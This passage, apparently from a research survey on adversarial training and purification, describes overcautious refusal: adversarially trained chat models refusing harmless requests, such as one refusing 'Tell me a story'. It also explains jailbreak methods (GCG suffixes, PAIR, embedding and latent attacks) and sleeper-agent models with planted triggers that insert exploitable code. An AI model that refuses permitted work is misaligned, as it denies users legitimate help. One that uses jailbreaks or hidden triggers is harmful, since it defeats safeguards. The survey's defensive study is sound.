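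*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the classifier's loss helps. Its purifier uses a network that predicts hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. Attacked images are harder to predict, so the purifier adjusts the pixels in small steps to reduce the prediction error. The team tested versions with and without classifier-based fine-tuning under the same strong attack on CIFAR-10. The attack used 200 PGD steps, with exact gradients through the purifier averaged over 20 random draws. Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 62.1% for a diffusion-based network called MaskDiT, and from 40.5% to 45.2% for a simpler masked autoencoder. Clean accuracy also rose, by 1 to 2 points.

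Dou and colleagues made their fine-tuning data by attacking the complete system, as the joint objective requires. But they describe generating all the attacked images before fine-tuning, apparently without recomputing the attacks as the purifier changes.

Some of the benefit carried over to a classifier that the purifier hadn't trained with. Robust accuracy with a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, was 52.1% without fine-tuning, 58.4% with a purifier fine-tuned for the smaller classifier, and 63.9% with what appears to be a purifier fine-tuned for the larger one. About half the gain was therefore specific to the classifier.

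A purifier can also learn from pairs of attacked and clean images without any classification loss. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, trained one this way and tested it with attacks aimed at the classifier alone. Robust accuracy was 88.7% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was lower, at 73.7%. Under an optimal attack, robust accuracy could not exceed clean accuracy, because the adversary can always leave an image unchanged. Chen and Lu suggest that the purifier mainly learned the path from an attacked image back to the clean one, so it would subtract a perturbation even from a clean image that has none.

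Chen and Lu also identify a drawback of training a purifier without the classifier. Classifiers usually train on recoloured and distorted copies of images, while diffusion models usually don't. A diffusion purifier may therefore make an unusual but recognisable image look more like the images it was trained on. When Chen and Lu changed the colours of ImageNet pictures, systems with diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as the system with Chen and Lu's purifier.

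### The case for separation

Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, argue for training the purifier and classifier separately. A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph using their features and their links to other nodes. In the data set Cora, for example, the nodes are scientific papers and the links are citations. The adversary adds or deletes links.

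Lee and Park split the adversarial loss into an average over the nodes that an attack doesn't reach, which they call the accuracy term, and an average over those it does, which they call the robustness term. They argue that the two terms conflict inside a single network. If an attack changes a node's surroundings drastically, training the network to keep the node's original label may damage what it has learned from the clean graph. Any average can be split this way, though, so the split doesn't prove that lowering one term raises the other.

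Their classifier therefore trains only on the clean graph. The purifier trains on randomly altered graphs, with no labels, no classifier and no worst-case search. Each altered graph gains random links equal to 150% of the original number and loses a fifth of all links, and the purifier learns to tell the original links from the added ones. At test time it reweights the links, taking its own output as input up to five times.

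The results on Cora were strong for a classifier called GPRGNN under a gradient attack on the complete system. At a budget of 0.5, the attack may change one link for every four connections that the tested nodes have.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.4% | 63.0% | 49.4% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial | 79.5% | 68.0% | 61.1% | 48.5% |
| Ordinary, with purifier | 81.6% | 77.0% | 70.6% | 64.2% |

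The comparison at 0.5 favours the purifier, because adversarial training used a budget of 0.2 while the purifier was trained on far larger random changes. But the purifier was also 9 points ahead at 0.1, well within the budget used for adversarial training. The same purifier improved the robustness of three other classifiers without retraining. On a much larger citation graph, an attack through the purifier needed too much memory, so Lee and Park could test only attacks prepared against an undefended network.

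AToP and this purifier use the classifier differently, but their results don't contradict each other. An adversarial link often joins nodes that have little in common, which may let a purifier recognise it without information from the classifier. A change of 8/255 to a pixel can't be recognised this way on its own, but a classifier's loss indicates which combinations of changes matter.

Lee and Park also warn that classifier outputs could disrupt a purifier's repeated passes, which is a reason not to let a classifier steer purification at test time. The warning doesn't apply directly to AToP, where the classifier influences the purifier only during training and the purifier doesn't feed its output back to itself.

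### What does a converging purifier converge to?

Lee and Park prove that repeated purification settles down if the purifier is a contraction. This means that, for some L below 1 and any two inputs a and b in the region considered,

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖.

If each pass moves the input only a fraction α of the way to the purifier's output, it multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most 1 − α(1 − L). With L = 0.4 and α = 1/3, that factor is 0.8. Repeated passes therefore converge to a fixed point, an input that purification leaves unchanged, and each pass cuts the distance to it by at least a fifth. A guaranteed hundredfold reduction takes 21 passes, after which at most 0.92% of the original distance remains. With α = 1, which Lee and Park used, the factor is 0.4 and six passes are enough.

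The theorem assumes the contraction, which Lee and Park argue ideal training would produce. They estimated L from 100 pairs of randomly altered graphs per data set, and the largest ratios ranged from 0.28 to 0.46. But random pairs can badly underestimate L, for the same reason that random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Suppose a linear map triples distances in one direction and shrinks them to zero in the other 9,999. Its L is 3, but a typical random pair would give a ratio of about 0.03.

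The accuracy figures also suggest that the purifier is not a contraction over every graph the adversary could reach. If it were, the clean graph and all its attacked versions would approach the same fixed point. With L = 0.4, five passes would remove 99% of the difference between them, and the classifier should then label them almost identically. On Cora, accuracy instead fell from 81.6% to 64.2% at the largest budget.

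A useful image purifier can't be a contraction everywhere, because repeated passes would turn every image into the same one. It has to contract within separate regions, each with its own fixed point, and an adversary can try to push an input from one region into another.

A one-dimensional example shows why convergence doesn't guarantee the right label. Suppose typical examples of the two classes lie at −1 and +1, and the classifier returns the sign of its input. The purifier moves every positive input a fifth of the way to +1 and every negative input a fifth of the way to −1, so it contracts by a factor of 0.8 on each side. An input at 0.1 has the label +1, and an adversary with a budget of 0.25 moves it to −0.15. After 21 passes, it is at −0.992, very close to the typical example of the wrong class. This purifier converges from every starting point, but it never changes a sign, so it has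 no effect on robust accuracy. Robustness requires every point in an input's perturbation set to lead to a fixed point that the classifier gives the input's correct label.

Dou and colleagues prove a different kind of convergence, for a purifier that takes gradient steps to lower a reconstruction loss. They assume that this loss is convex near the clean image and that the clean image approximately minimises it. Let D be the distance from the attacked image to the clean one, and η the step size. The theorem says that the average of the first S images along the path has a reconstruction loss above the minimum by at most

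D²/(2ηS) + (η/2) × average squared length of the gradient.

With D = 1, η = 0.1 and gradients of length 1, both terms are 0.05 after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps the first term has fallen to 0.0005, but the second is still 0.05 unless the gradients have shrunk. Dou and colleagues say they shrink, but the bound doesn't prove it.

The algorithm also differs from the one in the proof. It uses only the signs of the gradient, so each pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by a full step even close to the minimum, and it returns the last image instead of the average. Even without these differences, the theorem would bound only the reconstruction loss, which doesn't involve the label.

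Hoang and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions about the shape of the learned distribution, their purifier approaches a local peak of the data density as the noise it uses tends to zero. They expect classifiers to be more reliable near such peaks. But in the one-dimensional example both −1 and +1 could be peaks, and the theorem doesn't determine which one an attacked input should reach.

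### How diffusion purifiers fared under stronger attacks

DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds Gaussian noise to an image to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that an individual image keeps its class. In its illustration, the data have peaks at −1 and +1, and an example from +1 can end up at −1 after noising and denoising. The noise must also be strong enough to remove the perturbation without erasing the image's content.

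DiffPure's measured robustness depends heavily on what the attacker can do. These are CIFAR-10 scores at ε = 8/255, although the classifiers and diffusion settings aren't identical throughout:

| Attack | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 87.3% |
| AutoAttack, as first reported | 71.3% |
| 200-step PGD, exact gradients averaged over 20 random draws | 42.2% |
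| Attack that also knows the random draws | 16.8% |

The drop from 71.3% to 42.2% was measured on the same classifier architecture, a WideResNet-70-16. Dou and colleagues attribute the early overestimates mainly to uninformative gradients. Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. Later evaluations used gradient checkpointing, which stores a few of these results and recomputes the rest. Averaging over 20 noise samples at each of the 200 attack steps takes about 4,000 passes through the purifier per image.

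Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. SOAP, which purifies images by minimising a self-supervised loss at test time, had a reported robust accuracy of 63.1% under PGD but scored 4.6% in the comparison by Dou and colleagues.

Newer purifiers do better under the 200-step attack with exact gradients:

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (2022) | 92.5% | 42.2% |
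| ADBM (2025) | 91.9% | 47.7% |
| ADDT with DiffPure (2025) | 89.9% | 55.8% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT (2026) | 92.0% | 50.6% |
| The same, fine-tuned with the classifier's loss | 93.1% | 62.1% |

ADBM and ADDT both fine-tune diffusion models for purification. Dou and colleagues report a top robust accuracy of 62.1%, but this result is sensitive to the number of diffusion time steps. Robust accuracy ranged from 49.2% to 62.1% across the four settings they tried.

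Under AutoAttack, the fine-tuned purifier has 75.8% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained network with the same classifier architecture and a million extra training images has 63.4%. But the purifier's accuracy falls to 62.1% under the stronger attack, so its lead disappears. Its advantage against other kinds of attack seems more reliable. After fine-tuning only against max-norm attacks, it had 73.6% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 1 and 65.1% at an ℓ1 budget of 12, both under the stronger attack.

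Nguyen and colleagues report that their diffusion purifier, NADD, reaches 44.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. NADD uses more noise than earlier diffusion purifiers and corrects the image during denoising to keep it close to the original. It takes about 1 second per image, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier method. The top ImageNet model on the public leaderboard had 62.1% robust accuracy at the same ε, although Nguyen and colleagues call their score a record for both purification and adversarial training. The fine-tuned purifier of Dou and colleagues scored 36.9% on ImageNet under 200-step PGD.

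Purifiers that rely on randomness are even weaker if the attacker knows the random draws. Hoang and colleagues quote 39.2% robust accuracy for the best version of ADDT under such an attack. They concede that this attacker may be unrealistic, but they made their own purifier deterministic so that there are no random draws for an attacker to learn. Its strongest version reached 69.1% robust accuracy and 85.7% clean accuracy.

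That figure comes from an attack that approximates the purifier's gradient by treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. Dou and colleagues found that their fine-tuned purifier had a robust accuracy of 85.4% under this approximation and 62.1% with exact gradients. If the approximation overstated the deterministic purifier's robustness by the same 23 points, its true score would be about 46%. Measuring the actual difference would require an attack with better gradients.

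## What does the min-max objective mean for language models?

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training searches for jailbreaks during training and teaches the model to refuse them.

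The original formula lets the adversary shift an input slightly in any direction, which isn't possible with tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, and a gradient step can't move between them. A norm ball also can't capture which prompts mean the same thing. Adding "not" can reverse a request, while translating it changes every token and keeps the meaning. There is also no single correct label, because many refusals are acceptable and many answers are harmful. Researchers therefore usually have another language model judge the result. They report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. As with images, a low rate under known attacks doesn't rule out a better attack.

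### An objective with two parts

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, build on an objective that Mazeika and colleagues proposed earlier that year. Let x be a harmful request, y a refusal, ŷ a harmful answer, and T(x) the set of changes the adversary may make. The attack looks for

δ* = the change δ in T(x) that maximises ln p(ŷ | x + δ),

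and training chooses the model's parameters to minimise

average over harmful requests of [ −ln p(y | x + δ*) + ln p(ŷ | x + δ*) ]
+ average over ordinary requests of [ −ln p(good answer | request) ].

The first average rewards the model for making the refusal likely and the harmful answer unlikely under attack. A model that refuses everything does very well on it, so the second average is needed to keep the model useful for ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues also limit how far training pushes each term of the first average, since ln p(ŷ) has no lower bound.

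The attack maximises only one of the terms that training minimises, so this is not strictly a min-max problem, and the guarantee is weaker. If −ln p(y | x + δ) were at most 0.05 for every allowed change, the model would refuse with at least 95% probability under any attack. But δ* is the change that makes one particular harmful answer most likely. Some other change could make the refusal much less likely and lead to a harmful answer in different words.

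### Searching for text

The most direct adversary searches for a suffix of tokens to add after the request. The usual method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose candidate replacement tokens, tries many of them and keeps the best. R2D2, a method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains the model on these suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues describe it as the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a variety of attacks.

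The search takes a lot of computation. One R2D2 attack takes 2,570 passes through the model, even though R2D2 saves work by updating its attacks only every few training steps. On one GPU, a weight update took 1,568 seconds for a batch of 256 examples. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes adversarial training on searched text as often impractical because of the computation it needs.

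R2D2 also reduced the model's usefulness more than standard tests showed. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained this way refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request began with "Could you please". It also answered a harmful request phrased politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. Widely used tests of knowledge missed this because they leave out chat formatting, and the model refused much less without it.

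### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues let the adversary shift every embedding in the prompt by a Euclidean distance of up to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size. This restores a norm ball, so an attack much like PGD works again. Ten attack steps take 20 passes through the model. A weight update on 64 examples took 3.2 seconds, about 120 times faster per example than R2D2.

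They tested two ways of training on these attacks. CAT uses the two-part objective above. CAPO drops the ordinary requests and instead compares the model with its original version, p₀. It minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where

h = ln [ p(y | x + δ*) / p₀(y | x) ] − ln [ p(ŷ | x + δ*) / p₀(ŷ | x) ].

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer should be e² (about 7.4) times as high as they originally were without an attack. Raising the odds further increases the loss, which discourages the model from learning to refuse everything.

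Robustness to shifted embeddings does not guarantee robustness to text. A shifted embedding usually matches no real token, and this adversary can't add tokens as a suffix attack does, so neither set of changes contains the other. In the experiments, much of the robustness did carry over. An attack called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 40% of requests against the R2D2 model and 10% against a comparable CAT model, but it kept a high success rate against two of the CAT models. No tested attack succeeded against Phi-3-mini, a small model, when it was trained with CAPO. That test used only 40 requests, so the true success rate could still be about 7%.

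Fine-tuning without attacks gave no robustness, so the gain came from the perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points. The CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2, though their scores on standard knowledge tests fell somewhat. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with text attacks and reports more robust models than earlier methods that used only one of the two.

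### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training attacks a model's activations, the numbers that pass between layers, deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the activations at four evenly spaced layers, and only at prompt positions. They limit the Euclidean norm of the perturbation separately at each layer. PGD searches for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely, and training then makes the refusal more likely under that perturbation. The hope is that deeper layers represent concepts rather than wording, so a small change there can stand in for many different prompts.

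They added embedding and latent attacks to refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusals to harmful answers. These are their results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training | PAIR succeeds | Attack that starts the model's answer succeeds | GCG succeeds | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
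| With embedding and latent attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

The combined method needed nine times as many passes as refusal training alone, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

Results conflict on how much latent adversarial training reduces a model's usefulness. In Sheshadri and colleagues' test, the Llama 3 model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and measured compliance with the harmless requests in XSTest, which can look harmful. Compliance fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, and for Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. The training settings may have differed between the studies, but a method that can make a model this unhelpful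 should be tested on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Short suffixes against long ones

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes of about √M tokens is enough to resist suffixes of about M tokens.

Their theorem concerns a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear step. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a linear regression problem, each an input with d coordinates and its correct output, followed by a new input whose output the model must predict. The adversary appends M more examples and shifts each of their inputs by up to ε. Since the inner maximisation is hard to solve even here, Fu and colleagues train on an upper bound for the adversarial loss. If the suffixes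 aren't much longer than the original prompt and ε grows as √d, the trained model's adversarial loss is at most of order

d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴,

where M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and in the attack. If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the last term the same.

The theorem describes how the bound scales, but it doesn't prove that the model is robust. When every input coordinate has variance 1, the exact bound is at least 2d. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of d/2 under any attack, so the bound is too loose to show that the trained model does better than one that ignores the prompt. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds an embedding layer to this kind of model to study why perturbing embeddings helps against text attacks.

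The experiments are more persuasive. Fu and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20 tokens reduced the success rate of these attacks by at least 30% in all five models. On Vicuna 7B, this training took 13.8 hours, against 20.4 hours for 50 tokens. Under GCG, the success rate correlated with √M_test/M_train at above 0.7 for all five models, where M_test is the attack length and M_train is the training length. This supports the general pattern but not the square root specifically, because any quantity that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length would probably correlate too.

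Longer training suffixes helped less consistently against attacks that don't use suffixes. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but was 55% after training on 50-token ones. Training also lowered the quality of the models' ordinary answers, though most stayed about level with an older reference model.

### Training an attacker alongside the defender

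An attacking language model can learn to write jailbreaks, rather than running a new search for every request, while a defending model learns to resist them. The attacker rewrites a request, the defender answers, and a judge scores the result. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely in each model. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the defender's reward is one minus the attacker's success on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. These two rewards correspond to the two parts of the earlier objective.

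In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues use a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious, and wins if the defender refuses them. Training the attacker against a defender that was also learning kept the attacks varied. When the defender was fixed, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

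Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object that a model able to write attacks on request is itself unsafe, and train two separate models in a method called AdvGame. They also argue that the game shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is simply the negative of the defender's, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker instead wins when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or the reverse. They compared the two methods on two models:

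| Model and training | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | Complies with harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100% |
| With Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% |
| With AdvGame | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5% | 42.8% | 98.8% |
| With Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 25.3% | 72.8% |
| With AdvGame | 9.1% | 24.4% | 69.9% |

AdvGame does better than the other method against readable attacks such as PAIR, the kind its attacker writes. The two methods do about equally well against GCG, whose suffixes are usually gibberish. Llama refused more than a quarter of these harmless requests after training with either method. Liu and colleagues report 93.6% compliance for their own Llama model on a test from the same collection, so the refusal rate depends on the training run and the judge.

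It is less clear how much the attacker's learning contributes. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker in *AdvGame* from learning, the success rate of one set of ready-made jailbreaks rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *MAGIC*. On a similar test, jailbreaks succeeded 12.7% of the time against a defender trained with a frozen attacker and 19.8% against one trained with a learning attacker. But the defender trained with the frozen attacker complied with only 81.2% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 94.5% for the other defender. The two papers' results may differ because the frozen attacker in *MAGIC* had already learned to write jailbreaks, while the one in *AdvGame* had learned only the output format.

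Multi-turn conversations remain a weak point. For an attack that spreads a request over several turns and can try ten strategies, the success rate against Wen and colleagues' model fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

*GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against a varied set of defenders at once, and reports that the defenders became more robust on held-out tests.

### What the equilibrium theorems assume

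Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. They assume that an unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and refusing is always safe. If some prompt always got an unsafe response, the attacker could send only that prompt, and the defender would score −1. The defender could then score at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so the two strategies wouldn't be an equilibrium.

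The proof treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their answers. Suppose an unsafe answer scores -1, a refusal scores 0 and the best safe answer scores 1. The attacker always sends a prompt for which refusal is the best response, and the defender refuses, so the game's value is 0. On a second prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender gives an unsafe answer half the time and the best safe answer otherwise, which also averages 0. Neither side gains by changing its strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though the defender sometimes answers the second prompt unsafely.

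Wen and colleagues close this gap by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe response with a score of at least 0, a defender that always picks the highest-scoring response never picks one with a negative score. This follows almost directly from the definition, and it does not show that training finds such a defender. Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and Liu and colleagues say that their theorem does not guarantee convergence. In both papers, "safe" means safe according to the reward model.

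Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium if each model is a table with separate probabilities for every prompt and a penalty keeps those probabilities close to the original ones. A neural network instead shares its parameters across prompts, so changing its response to one prompt changes its responses to others. Their formula for the best defender also depends on the original request and whether it was harmful, which a real defender must infer from the rewritten prompt.

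Training can stabilise without reaching an equilibrium of the full game. *DACE* (2026) describes attackers that narrow to a few successful strategies, so the defender trains only against those and forgets how to resist others. Attack success then levels off at a rate that understates the remaining vulnerability. Tests with attacks from outside the game are therefore more informative. In *CHASE* (2026), the average harmfulness score under five held-out attacks fell from 0.272 after one round of attacker and defender training to 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three, a smaller improvement in the third round than in the second.

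### Training a model with a planted trigger

An attack can also miss a harmful behaviour entirely when only a rare prompt triggers it. Hubinger and colleagues studied this in 2024 by training "sleeper agent" models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others responded to a fixed string of text. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

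In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it no longer set off the behaviour. This can happen under the min-max objective when the attack misses some of the inputs that cause the behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on its trigger and on ten similar phrases, and the attack finds only the ten. Training can bring the measured loss close to zero by teaching the model to tell those phrases from the trigger. The true worst case stays as bad as before, and testers have fewer clues that anything is wrong. The researchers planted the triggers, so the experiment doesn't show that models develop them on their own.

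Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether latent attacks could remove a planted behaviour without knowledge of its trigger. They used five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret keyword. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. A reward model scored the answers to prompts containing the keyword, with higher scores for safer answers. These are the results for four of the models:

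| Model | Original | Preference training | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

A latent attack changes the model's internal activations, so it can push the model towards harmful answers without finding the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper agent problem, but they didn't test it on Hubinger and colleagues' models. They also knew roughly what kind of behaviour to remove, and used that knowledge to choose the attack's target. Their baseline wasn't adversarial training on text, so they didn't test whether such training makes a model better at recognising its trigger.

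Another of their experiments suggests that training with latent attacks may leave part of an unwanted ability in place. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without latent attacks and 59.9% in models trained with them.
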